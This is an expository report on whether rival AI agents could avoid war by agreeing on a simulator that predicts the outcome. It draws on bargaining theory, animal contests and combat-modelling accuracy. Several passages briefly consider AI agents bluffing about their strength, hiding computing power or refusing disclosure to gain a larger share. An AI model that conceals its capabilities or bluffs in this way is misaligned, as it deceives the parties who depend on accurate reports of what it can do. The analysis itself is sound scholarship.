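# Settling conflicts between AI agents by agreed simulation of the outcome

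## What it means to settle a conflict by simulation

Settling a conflict by simulation is a proposed alternative to fighting. Two rivals agree on a model of how a fight between them would go, run it, and divide what they dispute according to its prediction. Most writing on the idea concerns advanced AI agents, which might be able to inspect each other's workings and commit to a result in ways that governments cannot. The reasoning is older and comes mainly from political science research on why states go to war even though war harms both sides.

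A fight here means any contest in which two sides take losses to win something they both want. War between armies is the familiar case, but two AI agents might also fight by cyberattack, by sabotage, or by destroying resources to keep them from each other. The stake is what they dispute. The simulator is the model that predicts the fight, together with whoever runs it. Its output is the verdict, usually a probability that one side would win. Before anyone sees the verdict, the two sides adopt a settlement rule, which turns a verdict into a division of the stake.

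Suppose that A and B dispute a stake worth 100 to each of them. If they fought, A would win all of it with probability 0.6, and each side would use up resources worth 10. Instead, they run a simulator that both trust. It returns 0.6 as A's probability of winning, so under the simplest settlement rule A takes 60 and B takes 40. Fighting would have given A an expected 50 (60 minus 10) and B an expected 30 (40 minus 10), so the settlement leaves each side 10 better off.

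The example assumes that both sides gave the simulator honest information, believe its verdict, and hand over what they owe afterwards. Most of the difficulty is in meeting those assumptions, but this report explains the arithmetic first.

### The bargaining range

A side's war payoff is what it expects to get from fighting, which is its chance of winning times the stake, minus its cost. For A this is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and for B it is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. The payoffs add up to 80, which is 20 less than the stake because fighting would destroy that much value. Neither side has a reason to fight if A gets at least 50 and B gets at least 30, so A's share can be anywhere between 50 and 70, an interval called the bargaining range.

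In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) proved that such a range exists under fairly weak assumptions. He set the stake at 1 and wrote p for A's chance of winning. If neither side minds risk, both would rather settle than fight when A's share is between p minus A's cost of fighting and p plus B's cost. The proof assumes a true probability of victory, which the sides may estimate differently so long as they know that only one number can be right. It also assumes that the stake is divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling, meaning each likes half the stake for certain at least as much as a coin toss for the whole. Fearon grants that an indivisible stake could in principle cause a rational war, but he doubts that many stakes are indivisible, since the parties can usually add side payments, link other issues or draw lots.

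Costs in this model are relative to what a side hopes to win. A side that sees little to gain from victory therefore has high costs, even if the fight would do it little damage.

On Fearon's account, an explanation of war has to show why two sides fail to agree on any of a range of deals that both prefer to fighting. The common explanation, that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, explains very little, because a side can expect to gain from fighting and still prefer a deal. A expects 50 from fighting but would rather have 55 by agreement.

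### How much disagreement a deal can survive

So far A and B have agreed that A's chance is 0.6. Real rivals often disagree, each thinking better of its own chances than the other does. Write S for the stake, a for the chance A gives itself, b for the chance B gives itself, and c with a subscript for each side's cost. A will accept a share x only if

x ≥ aS − c_A

and B will accept the remainder only if

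S − x ≥ bS − c_B.

Adding the two lines and dividing by S gives the condition under which some x satisfies both:

a + b ≤ 1 + (c_A + c_B) / S.

Under the tolerance rule, a deal exists as long as the two sides' beliefs about their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of fighting as a fraction of the stake. In the running example, this limit is 1.2.

| A's belief in A | B's belief in B | Sum | A's minimum | B's minimum | Result |
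|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 50 | 30 | 20 to spare |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 60 | 35 | 5 to spare |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 60 | 40 | exactly one deal |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 70 | 40 | no deal; demands exceed the stake by 10 |

Under this rule, a simulation can make a deal possible without bringing the two sides to the same belief. In the last row, a verdict that moves their beliefs by a combined 0.1 is enough. A deal is harder to reach when the costs of fighting are small relative to the stake. If the stake were 1,000 and the costs stayed at 10 each, the ceiling would drop to 1.02, and a very small difference of opinion would be enough to rule out a deal.

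The rule establishes only that some deal exists, not that a particular deal will work. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.4, the sum is 1.15, and any share for A between 65 and 70 would satisfy both. A 60–40 split would fail because A would rather fight than take 60.

### Why rational parties still fight

Fearon finds two explanations convincing. The first is private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it. Private information is what one side knows about its own strength, likely losses or resolve that the other does not.

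Fearon starts from an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If A and B disagree about who would win, they must know different things (or at least one of them reasons imperfectly, which Fearon counts as a different kind of explanation). Pooling what they know would end the disagreement and reveal the deals. They don't pool it because each side wants a large share as well as to avoid the fight. A weak B gains by claiming to be strong, and a strong B would make the same claim, so A learns nothing from hearing it. A side can make its claims more believable by doing something a weaker side would not dare to do, such as mobilising troops, but such actions often work because they carry a real risk of war.

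A side can also hurt its chances of winning by being honest about its strength. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Those probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, so by the tolerance rule, a deal would have existed only if the two governments had expected the war to cause combined losses of around half the value of what they disputed. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

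*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) shows that optimism on both sides does not lead to war in settings where a war happens only if both sides turn down a settlement. Roughly, each side's readiness to fight is evidence about what it knows, and a rational opponent takes that evidence into account. Mutual optimism therefore explains less about why wars begin than is commonly thought.

Two sides can agree about their relative strength and still fight. Suppose both accept that A would win with probability 0.6, but A does not know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30. B will let A take up to 70 of the 100 at stake if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 30. If A makes a single final demand, it can ask for 70 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 90 and risk a fight worth 50 to it. A does better on average by asking for 90 if it thinks B's cost is more likely to be 30 than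 10. A simulator that reports only who would win does not remove A's uncertainty about B's costs, so it needs to report something about costs too.

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem: a deal fails, even though both sides want it now, because one of them will later gain by breaking it. He compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shootout but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. The same happens between states, or between AI agents, when striking first brings a large advantage. If A would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.5 by defending, A needs 65 to stay peaceful. B, who would win half the time by attacking first, needs 40. The total is more than 100, so no peaceful division holds by itself, even though neither side has any secrets. In general, no such division holds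 when the gap between A's two probabilities is larger than the total cost of fighting as a fraction of the stake, which is again 0.2 here. A shift in power over time can cause similar trouble, since a side that is growing stronger cannot easily promise not to use its strength later.

A simulation directly addresses the problem of private information if it includes that information. It does not directly address commitment problems, because two sides may agree completely about the verdict and still be unable to rely on each other to honour it.

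### Where the idea comes from

The idea that calculation might replace combat is about two centuries old. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz considered and rejected it in *On War*. If governments fought from calculation alone, he reasoned, they could simply compare their forces, and their armies would never need to meet. The result would be a kind of war by algebra. But he thought the wars of his own time had taught theorists how large a part passion plays in fighting.

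The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* (1904) that exact knowledge of the two sides' relative strength would be the best protection against a fight, but that very often they can get it only by fighting. Simulation is an attempt to get that knowledge without a fight. Simmel also cites Kant's view that a war without any restraint on treachery must end in extermination, because it destroys the trust in the enemy that any peace requires. Enemies who mean to settle by simulation need at least some of that trust before they begin.

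The version for AI agents appears in a June 2017 discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI. The post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, was mostly about how an AI could trust a successor it had designed. In the comments, one participant argued that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, since neither can prove its goals to the other. Another replied that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational agents would agree on the likely outcome and trade in that proportion. When a third brought up Fearon's two explanations, the second participant explicitly proposed that the two AIs choose a procedure that predicts the outcome of the war and commit in advance to accept its result as binding. The participant suggested either a simulated war or a real war confined to 1% of the universe. A small real war is harder to fake than a simulation, but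 it still destroys something and may not go the way a large one would.

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar idea, the values handshake. In his story, an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips meets one whose goal is to fill it with thumbtacks. Both can predict who would win a war and how, so they have little reason to fight. If the odds are 60 to 40, they rewrite themselves as a single agent that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in that ratio. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a wiki entry on the post, interprets its April Fool's Day publication as a way of keeping plausible deniability. The handshake divides control over a merged agent's goals, while the LessWrong proposal divides resources. The handshake also assumes that the two agents already know and agree on the odds, whereas a simulator is supposed to produce that agreement.

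*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) made the idea a research question. Jesse Clifton wrote this research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. He takes a case from the political scientist Robert Powell in which two countries dispute a territory that they cannot split. If they fight, each country's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the territory's value, minus the cost of fighting. If they instead run a "mutually trusted war-simulator" once and give the whole territory to the simulated winner, each country has the same chance of getting it and avoids the cost. In the running example, A would get all 100 with probability 0.6.

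Clifton notes that if the two sides disagree about how strength translates into victory, or about how likely each kind of opponent was to begin with, they will have to bargain over those questions too, and that bargain could break down for the same reasons as the first. They could defer to a third party that makes its estimates from public data, but the agenda leaves open what such a party would have to be like for both sides to trust its judgement. It adds that the costs of fighting are probably private as well, and that it may be especially unrealistic to expect the two sides to agree on starting estimates of those costs.

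### The optimists' case, and the first reply to it

The optimist on LessWrong argued that both agents have an interest in avoiding waste, and that superintelligent agents (ones far more capable than any human) should be able to find a way to get what they both want. If an account of rationality predicts that they will fail, the optimist said, what it describes should not be called rationality. The optimist did not claim to know how the procedure would work, and conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which almost nothing is known.

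This argument has some merit, because in the running example a successful procedure is worth 20 to the two sides together, which gives them a strong reason to look hard for one. The optimist also sketched an answer to the problem of secrets. If A says it has a hidden advantage that it would lose by revealing, B can commit in advance to give A a larger share if an agreed check confirms the claim. A then has much less to lose by allowing the check.

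The part about rationality is weaker. It comes close to making the claim true by definition, and it leaves open whether any actual AI agent would be rational in the required sense. One participant pointed out that an AI need not be a unified agent. If the part that decides on war can keep most of the gains and push the losses onto other parts, it may prefer a war that is bad for the whole.

The participant who had brought up Fearon gave the most important reply, which was that if a lack of information sometimes makes agents fight instead of bargaining, it might also sometimes make them fight instead of agreeing to exchange information. Suppose A believes that B would win with probability 0.4, but the real probability is 0.2. An accurate simulation would give B about 20, while ordinary bargaining, based on A's mistaken belief, might give it 40. So B has good reason to refuse the simulation.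 A might take the refusal as a sign of weakness, but a strong B could also refuse, to avoid revealing a weapon that works only while it is secret. The refusal therefore leaves A nearly as uncertain as it was at the start.

The participant called this an amateur hunch and proposed testing it with a simple game in which one side privately learns how much a fight would harm it, then either bargains or issues a demand. The test would add an earlier move in which the two sides can agree to reveal information, and check whether any fighting is left. Theorems on bargaining with private information, some of which already existed, give the hunch a good deal of support. They show that when either side may refuse a settlement and a fight would do little enough harm, no procedure can guarantee peace. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which extends Fearon's list to advanced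 AI, includes private information, together with incentives not to disclose it, among the few conditions under which agents that maximise expected value can still end up in wasteful conflict.

The proposal could still work. The optimist's promise to reward a confirmed advantage changes what a strong side gains from disclosure, and AI agents may be able to check claims and keep secrets in ways that states never could. Whether those methods are good enough depends on the details of each step.

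### The procedure

In order, two sides that want to settle by simulation have to do the following:

1. Find out whether anyone can predict a fight of this kind well enough to bring their beliefs within the tolerance rule.
2. Model how the opponent would act in the fight, allowing for the fact that the opponent may be modelling them and may change its plans because of the simulation.
3. Choose a simulator that both trust, and adopt a settlement rule before either side has seen a verdict.
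4. Report their own strength, costs and resolve, under terms that make honesty pay.
5. Check that the capabilities each side has declared are real.
6. Run the simulation without giving away secrets that would help the other side if they ended up fighting after all.
7. Apply the settlement rule to the verdict and divide the stake.
8. Accept the division, or reject it and face whatever consequences they agreed on beforehand.
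9. Keep to the settlement afterwards, including when one side has grown strong enough to do better by breaking it.

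## How animals settle contests by assessing each other

Some animals settle disputes by predicting which rival would win a fight. Two red deer stags that want the same group of females may roar at each other until one walks off. Biologists usually interpret this as a sign that the stag that leaves has judged that it would lose. They have studied when animals assess their rivals in this way for about fifty years, and recent reviews suggest that it is less common than they once thought.

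### Why it pays to assess

Biologists call an animal's ability to win a fight its resource-holding potential, or RHP. The zoologist Geoff Parker introduced the idea in 1974 as "resource-holding power". According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023), he was thinking of male dung flies that hold on to a female while rivals try to take her. RHP depends on size and weapons, and also on circumstances such as a better position. Parker treated the value of the prize to each rival separately.

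Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, worked out when an animal should act on a difference in RHP. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is stable if, once a whole population follows it, no rare alternative does better.

Suppose that a prize is worth 10 points and a serious injury loses an animal 20. A Hawk always fights. A Dove only displays, and leaves if its rival attacks. An Assessor fights if it is stronger than its rival and otherwise acts like a Dove. Assume for now that Assessors judge strength perfectly and that the stronger animal always wins.

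Two Assessors never fight. Each is the stronger one half the time, so an Assessor among Assessors earns ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. A Hawk among Assessors takes the prize from weaker rivals, but stronger ones fight back and injure it, so it earns ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5. A Dove gets nothing from stronger Assessors and wins half its contests with weaker ones, which also only display, so it earns 2.5. Since both earn less than 5, neither Hawks nor Doves can spread among Assessors. But an Assessor would do worse than a Dove if judging each rival reduced its payoff by more than 2.5.

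If no animal could assess its rival, the stable behaviour would be to fight half the time. A quarter of meetings would then become fights, and the average animal would earn 2.5, half of what it earns with assessment.

The stronger animal does not have to win every time. If it wins with probability x, a Hawk among Assessors earns 10 − 15x, which is below 5 whenever x is above one third. Injuries must be serious enough to deter the weaker animal, though. If an injury subtracted only 2 from an animal's payoff, a weaker animal with a 40% chance of winning would expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 from a fight, and would have no reason to leave.

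Animal contests are only partly comparable to the running example. The weaker animal gives up the whole prize because its war payoff is below zero. B's war payoff is 30, so B would fight rather than leave with nothing. When the losses from fighting are small relative to the stake, rivals have to divide the stake or find a way to commit to a lottery for it.

### When assessment goes wrong

Animals can avoid a fight even when they wrongly predict who would win it. Suppose two rams can both see which has the larger horns, but horn size is a poor guide to who would win. Maynard Smith and Parker found that horn size could still settle the contest, because both rams know which of them is supposed to leave. The rams risk a fight when each thinks its own horns are larger.

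In one species of swallowtail butterfly, males occupy hilltops, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges it. The researcher Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the days between. After two weeks, Gilbert released both on the same day, and they fought for a long time and injured themselves. Ownership probably settles these disputes normally, but here both males had owned the hilltop.

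Even a rule that the stronger animal gives way can be stable. If an injury harms an animal twice as much as the prize would benefit it, the rule is stable as long as the stronger animal would win fewer than two fights in three. Maynard Smith and Parker doubt that such rules occur in nature, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how wrong a shared verdict can be before the side it harms would rather fight.

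They also modelled animals that make mistakes. Animals come in two sizes, and large ones always beat small ones. Each animal judges whether its rival is larger, smaller or equal, and is wrong one time in three. With the same prize and injury as before, the stable behaviour is to fight a rival that looks smaller, yield to one that looks larger, and fight one time in five when the rival looks equal. Both animals then fight in about 7% of meetings, compared with 25% without assessment. Fairly poor judgement therefore prevents most fights in this model, although the animals have the advantage of never mistaking a larger rival for a smaller one.

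### Learning during the contest

Rivals can also learn about each other as the contest goes on. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar described this in 1983 in their sequential assessment model, which works as follows:

1. The rivals go through a bout, such as a display or a shoving match, and each gets a noisy impression of how their strengths compare.
2. Each animal combines the new impression with its earlier ones. Random errors partly cancel, so four equally noisy impressions give an average with half the error of one.
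3. An animal gives up if its estimate of its own relative strength falls below a threshold. The threshold is lenient at first, when one bad bout could be bad luck, and becomes stricter as evidence builds up.
4. If neither gives up, they go through another bout or move to a more dangerous kind of contest, which costs more but is also more informative.

A large difference in strength shows up within a few bouts. A difference half as large takes roughly four times as many bouts to detect with the same confidence, so near equals should have the longest and most harmful contests. Enquist later tested the model's predictions on a cichlid fish in aquaria, and Grodwohl and Parker report that the tests were successful. Near equals fight for so long partly because the winner gets the whole prize. If they could divide it, a small error about their relative strength would change the shares only slightly.

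Maynard Smith and Parker had already worked through a simpler version. The prize is worth 10, and the penalties for losing the first five rounds are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An animal decides whether to continue based only on the result of the last round.

| Chance that the stronger animal wins each round | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or 1 | leave after losing the first round |
| 0.85 or 0.9 | leave after losing the second |
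| 0.7 to 0.8 | leave after losing the third |
| 0.5 (equals) | 28% leave after losing the first; 72% continue for four rounds |

### The evidence from red deer

Red deer stags have good reason to avoid fights. Clutton-Brock (1982) reports in *The Functions of Antlers* that on the Scottish island of Rum, as many as 6% of rutting stags are permanently injured each year, and about a quarter show some damage. In two Russian samples, the rut accounted for 13% and 29% of adult male deaths. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979) found in *The logical stag* that stags fight most often and most intensely where there is most to gain, and tend to avoid rivals they are unlikely to beat.

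Stags might judge a rival by his roaring. Loud and frequent roaring is tiring, so a stag in poor condition may be unable to keep it up. The challenger has to tire himself too, because a stag guarding females starts at a low rate and shows what he can do only if the challenger roars hard. Roars also contain resonances, which are frequencies that the throat and mouth strengthen. These should depend on the length of the vocal tract, which makes it hard for a small stag to sound like a large one. Reby and McComb analysed a large collection of roars from free-ranging stags to find out which features carry honest information.

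In a playback experiment, researchers altered the resonances of recorded roars to imitate stags of different sizes. Stags paid more attention to larger-sounding callers and roared back more. They also stretched their own vocal tracts further, which would have made them sound larger. So stags listen for size, but the experiment doesn't show that they give way to rivals that sound larger.

There is weaker evidence that deer assess each other through other displays. Clutton-Brock found little good evidence that stags judge each other by their antlers. One study that linked antler size to rank used a penned group of one two-year-old and three three-year-olds, two of them castrated. Male fallow deer often walk side by side during a contest, apparently to compare bodies. However, *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer, Dama dama, a lateral display of individual quality?* found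 no evidence that the walk displays size or weapons, or that it is associated with less risky fighting.

### Many animals may be tracking only themselves

For years, biologists tested for assessment by comparing the length of a contest with the difference in size between the rivals. In almost every species, contests were shorter when the difference was bigger, so biologists concluded that each animal was judging the other, which is called mutual assessment.

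In Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?*, the biologists Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood explain what was wrong with the test. Taylor and Elwood's *The mismeasure of animal contests* describes a computer simulation in which animals knew nothing about their rivals and each continued until it reached its own limit, which is self-assessment. The simulated contests showed the same pattern, because when two animals differ greatly in size, the loser is almost always small, and small animals reach their limit sooner.

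A better test looks at losers and winners separately. Losers should give up sooner against larger winners if they judge their rivals, but the winner's size should make no difference if they track only themselves. However, a larger rival may also do damage faster, pushing the loser to its limit sooner without the loser judging anything. Biologists call this cumulative assessment, and they can check for it by matching rivals for size and comparing small pairs with large ones.

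| How the loser decides | Larger loser | Larger winner | Larger pair, evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assessment | longer contest | shorter contest | no effect |
| Self-assessment | longer | no effect | longer |
| Cumulative assessment | longer | shorter | longer |

Several well-known cases failed the better test. In one orb-weaving spider, the winner's size has no effect on how long a contest lasts, even though males pause during fights to stretch out their long front legs, apparently to compare them. A reanalysis showed that stalk-eyed flies, which had seemed to compare the width of their eye stalks, use only their own size.

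*All by myself?* (2019), a meta-analysis, found that contests last longer when the loser is stronger but found no pattern for winners. In *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?* (2025), Massote, Palaoro and colleagues covered 36 species. The 22 species that fight with weapons fitted self-assessment on average. Of the 14 with less costly contests, five fitted self-assessment, five fitted mutual assessment and four fitted neither. The researchers had expected the opposite, with mutual assessment most common where fights are dangerous.

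This weakens the animal precedent considerably. Under self-assessment, no animal forecasts the result. The weaker one usually loses, but only after both have gone through most of the contest that a simulation is supposed to replace. However, the reviews rely on how long contests last, so they capture little about animals that turn away before a contest starts. The better evidence for assessment comes from that early stage. In mangrove killifish, smaller fish back down during displays when the rival is much larger, but once a fight starts, the fish seem to learn nothing more about each other.

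Massote and colleagues suggest that animals with weapons may ignore their rival's strength because they have so much to lose. In some fig wasps, losers rarely get to breed at all, and males often fight to the death. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) models such contests and finds that the outcome depends largely on the value of the prize compared with the value of the animal's future. An AI agent that expects to be destroyed if it gives way is in a similar position, so even an accurate forecast of defeat might not persuade it to settle.

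### Bluffing

Some animals look stronger than they are. A male fiddler crab uses his one very large claw as both a signal and a weapon. In some species, a male that loses this claw grows a replacement that is about as long but lighter and weaker, and rivals cannot easily see the difference. Mantis shrimps threaten intruders before striking. One that has just moulted has a soft body and cannot fight properly, but it may still threaten an intruder, and the bluff sometimes works.

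Bluffing can work even when it is common. Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 10 and an injury counts as −20, and that a challenger always beats a bluffer and always loses to a strong rival. If a fraction f of threats are bluffs, a challenger gains 10f − 20(1 − f) on average, which is positive only if more than two thirds of threats are bluffs. This threshold is higher when injuries are worse.

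Maynard Smith and Parker found that bluffing spreads if rivals cannot detect it. It works especially well for animals that look large but behave according to their true size, because they do not pick fights they would lose. The two researchers expect animals to get better at telling real strength from apparent strength, which should limit bluffing. But seeing through a bluff is not always an advantage. An animal that knows a larger-looking rival is really its equal may end up in a fight that an animal fooled by the bluff would have avoided. In their model, if such cases are as common as those in which the knowledge helps, seeing through bluffs is an advantage only when the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize.

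An animal's body also limits how much it can bluff. *Evolutionary variation in the mechanics of fiddler crab claws* points out that a claw built purely for show would save energy but could not defend a territory. This matters because a crab that bluffs will sometimes meet a rival that does not back down.

### What carries over to AI agents

A threat or display is believable between AI agents, as between stags, because a weak contestant would lack the resources to produce it. Completing a task that requires enormous computing power would be reasonable evidence of having that power, whereas even a weak agent can claim to be strong. Whether agents can prove their capabilities more directly is a separate problem. The possibility of a real fight also discourages bluffing, because an agent that demands too much may have to fight with the strength it actually has.

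AI agents also have an advantage over animals such as rams, which can each think they have the larger horns. Two agents that run the same simulator see the same verdict, though they may still disagree about whether it is right.

AI agents also lack other conditions that help animals assess rivals. Deer that judged rivals badly left fewer offspring, so selection improved the species' judgement over many generations. Two powerful AI agents might have only one major conflict, with no similar conflicts to learn from. Developers could train agents on simulated conflicts, but the agents would then learn any mistakes in the simulations.

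A stag also cannot hide its body from a rival standing in front of it, but an AI agent can conceal computing power or acquire more after a display. An agent that reveals a flaw in its rival's software may be unable to exploit that flaw once the rival repairs it, whereas a stag keeps its antlers and muscles after roaring. These differences make Simmel's problem, that rivals often learn their relative strength only by fighting, harder to solve for AI agents than for deer.

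## How well conflict outcomes can be predicted

A settlement can work even if the simulator's verdict is inexact. In the running example, the bargaining range is 50 to 70, so a verdict that sets A's share can be off by 0.1 in either direction before one side would do better by fighting. If fighting cost each side 2 instead of 10, the verdict could be off by only 0.02.

A wrong prediction can still prevent a fight if both sides believe it. Rams, for example, can avoid a fight by comparing horn size, even when the ram with the smaller horns would have won. But each side knows something about its own strength and has little reason to replace its own estimate with one from a model that has no track record. Models of war have predicted winners fairly well but losses poorly.

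### Lanchester's square law

The best-known mathematical model of combat is the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. Suppose A has x units and B has y. Each of A's units destroys a enemy units per hour, and each of B's destroys b. Then

dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax.

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides one equation by the other and integrates, which gives

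ax² − by² = constant.

A side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and has more units to lose. The difference between the two sides' strengths never changes sign, so the stronger side wins and only the weaker one can be wiped out.

Suppose A has 100 units and B has 80.

| B's effectiveness relative to A's | A's strength | B's strength | Result |
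|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,400 | A wins with 60 left |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 9,600 | A wins with 20 left |
| 1.5625 | 10,000 | 10,000 | neither side wins |
| 1.6 | 10,000 | 10,240 | B wins with about 12 left |

An analyst who estimated B's effectiveness at 1.5 when it was really 1.6 would be off by about 6% and would predict the wrong winner.

The formula gives a winner, but most settlement rules need a probability. One way to get one is to treat the inputs as uncertain. A wins whenever B's relative effectiveness is below 1.5625, so if it is equally likely to be anything from 1.4 to 1.7, A's chance of winning is 0.54. If the range is really 1.45 to 1.75, A's chance is only 0.38. Shifting the estimate by 0.05 therefore changes A's chance by more than the running example can tolerate. This problem disappears when the two sides are far from equal. If B's units were only about as good as A's,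 for example, A would win despite an error of 0.05.

The choice of equation matters as much as the inputs. Lanchester also had a linear law, in which strength is proportional to numbers, for hand-to-hand combat or for fire aimed at an area instead of at particular targets. If A has 100 units and B has 80 that are each 1.5 times as effective, A wins under the square law, but under the linear law B's strength is 120 against A's 100 and B wins with about 13 units left.

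Tactics can reverse the result too. The square law assumes that everyone fights at once. If B's units were only as good as A's but B fought A's force in two halves of 50, one after the other, B would beat the first half with 62 units left and the second with 37 left.

### How well the equations fit real battles

The square law's best case is the 1945 Battle of Iwo Jima. In 1954, the analyst J. H. Engel fitted the law to American troop numbers from the battle and judged the fit good by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the work with modern computing and found an R² of 0.994, where 1 means the model reproduces all the variation in the data and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average.

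However, the linear law scored 0.90, and the logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own troop numbers, scored 0.94. These equations describe very different kinds of fighting, so a high score is weak evidence for any of them. Stymfal also chose the coefficients after the fact and had daily figures only for the Americans, so the Japanese figures came from the model.

Analysts have daily figures for both sides at Kursk and the Ardennes, two other large battles of the Second World War, but the fit is much worse. In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) found that none of the three laws fitted well or consistently beat the others. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) gives the R² values in that work as around 0.1 for Kursk and at most about 0.3 for the Ardennes. Another team counted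 only the troops who were fighting each day at Kursk, and got an R² of 0.62 for the linear law and 0.29 for the square law. Dividing the battle into four phases raised R² to about 0.8 for all three laws, but using the average losses in each phase did equally well, so the equations did not improve the fit.

Pincombe and colleagues also found that, for most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in action. Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers fire more shots.

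The law an analyst chooses can change which side is predicted to win a new battle, as in the example above, and the historical data do not show which law to choose. Lucas and Turkes conclude that the choice does not matter, because with the right coefficients all the laws give about the same result, but this is true only for describing a battle that has already happened. MacKay reports that the best-fitting exponents vary enormously from battle to battle, and thinks this type of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle.

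### Models that try to pick the winner

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, built more elaborate models that included human factors as well as troop numbers and weapons. *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2010) reviews nearly forty years of tests. In 1973, an early version was 95% accurate on 21 battles from the Second World War. In 1979, a later version correctly predicted success or failure in about 85% of 66 battles, and its casualty estimates were off by up to 40%. Lawrence suspects that the early figures include corrections made to the model in response to those same tests. More than half of the 66 battles had also appeared in the earlier data.

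A better test of Dupuy's model, in 1996, used 76 smaller battles from 1918 onwards that historians had collected for other purposes, and nobody adjusted the model beforehand. *Validating A Combat Model (Part IV)* (Lawrence, 1997) reports that the model predicted the right winner in about 75% of the battles after the First World War, but in only 57% of the battles from that war, for which Dupuy had not designed it.

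Adding a value for how skilled each army was raised the figure from 75% to 90%. But the testers worked out these values from the first run on the same battles, so some of the improvement comes from hindsight. Lawrence defends the values as fairly consistent for a given pair of armies. American troops, for example, were on average 1.6 times as effective as the North Vietnamese army, though over only three battles.

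It is also hard to say how good 75% is. The model could return a win, a draw or a loss, so random guessing would be right a third of the time, but always predicting that the attacker would win might do much better. Lawrence would have liked to compare the model with a rival one. The tests were also in-house, since the model belongs to the Dupuy Institute, where Lawrence worked. Even so, according to Lawrence, most combat models in use at the US Defense Department had never been validated.

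Political scientists have a cruder measure for whole conflicts between states, the capability ratio, which compares resources such as troops, military spending and industry. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it predicts how military disputes end barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning to build a new score from the same data, and its improvement over guessing was about ten times as large. Much of the ratio's failure therefore came from how scholars had combined the data. But the new score's improvement may still be modest, so two rivals could not assume that it is accurate enough to divide what they are disputing.

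### The Gulf War and Ukraine

Before the 1991 Gulf War, several analysts published forecasts of American casualties. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016) give the main ones.

| Forecast | Method | US casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, as reported in the press | reportedly computer models | 20,000–30,000 killed and wounded |
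| Barry Posen | casualty rates from past wars | 4,000–10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein | computer model | 3,000–16,000 |
| Dupuy, for a frontal assault | computer model and past casualty rates | 5,335–16,645 |
| Dupuy, for long air attacks and raids before a ground assault | computer model and past casualty rates | 1,451–10,479 |
| John Mearsheimer | judgement of each side's quality | under 1,000 killed |
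| Actual result | | 148 killed, 467 wounded |

These analysts all expected the US-led coalition to win, but most were badly wrong about the losses. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* reports that the US Third Army forecast up to 20,000 American casualties in the first five days and a six-month war, which in fact lasted about six weeks. Mearsheimer's forecast was the most accurate, and he used no quantitative model.

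Part of the error came from bad inputs. Dupuy assumed that 480,000 Iraqi troops would face 435,000 coalition troops. The institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) reports that only about 336,000 Iraqi troops were in and near Kuwait, and that desertion and bombing reduced them to around 210,000 before the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000. After the war, Dupuy reran the calculation with revised assumptions and got 70 killed and 417 wounded for the ground phase, but he did not publish the details, so nobody can tell whether the inputs were the only problem. Epstein's defence, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991), was that "The Iraqis didn't resist." That may well be true, but a forecaster has to estimate an army's will to fight before the war starts.

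Errors about losses can prevent a settlement even when the simulator correctly predicts who would win. If it overestimated B's losses from fighting as 30 when they would be 10, A might demand 80 in good faith, and B would rather fight than accept.

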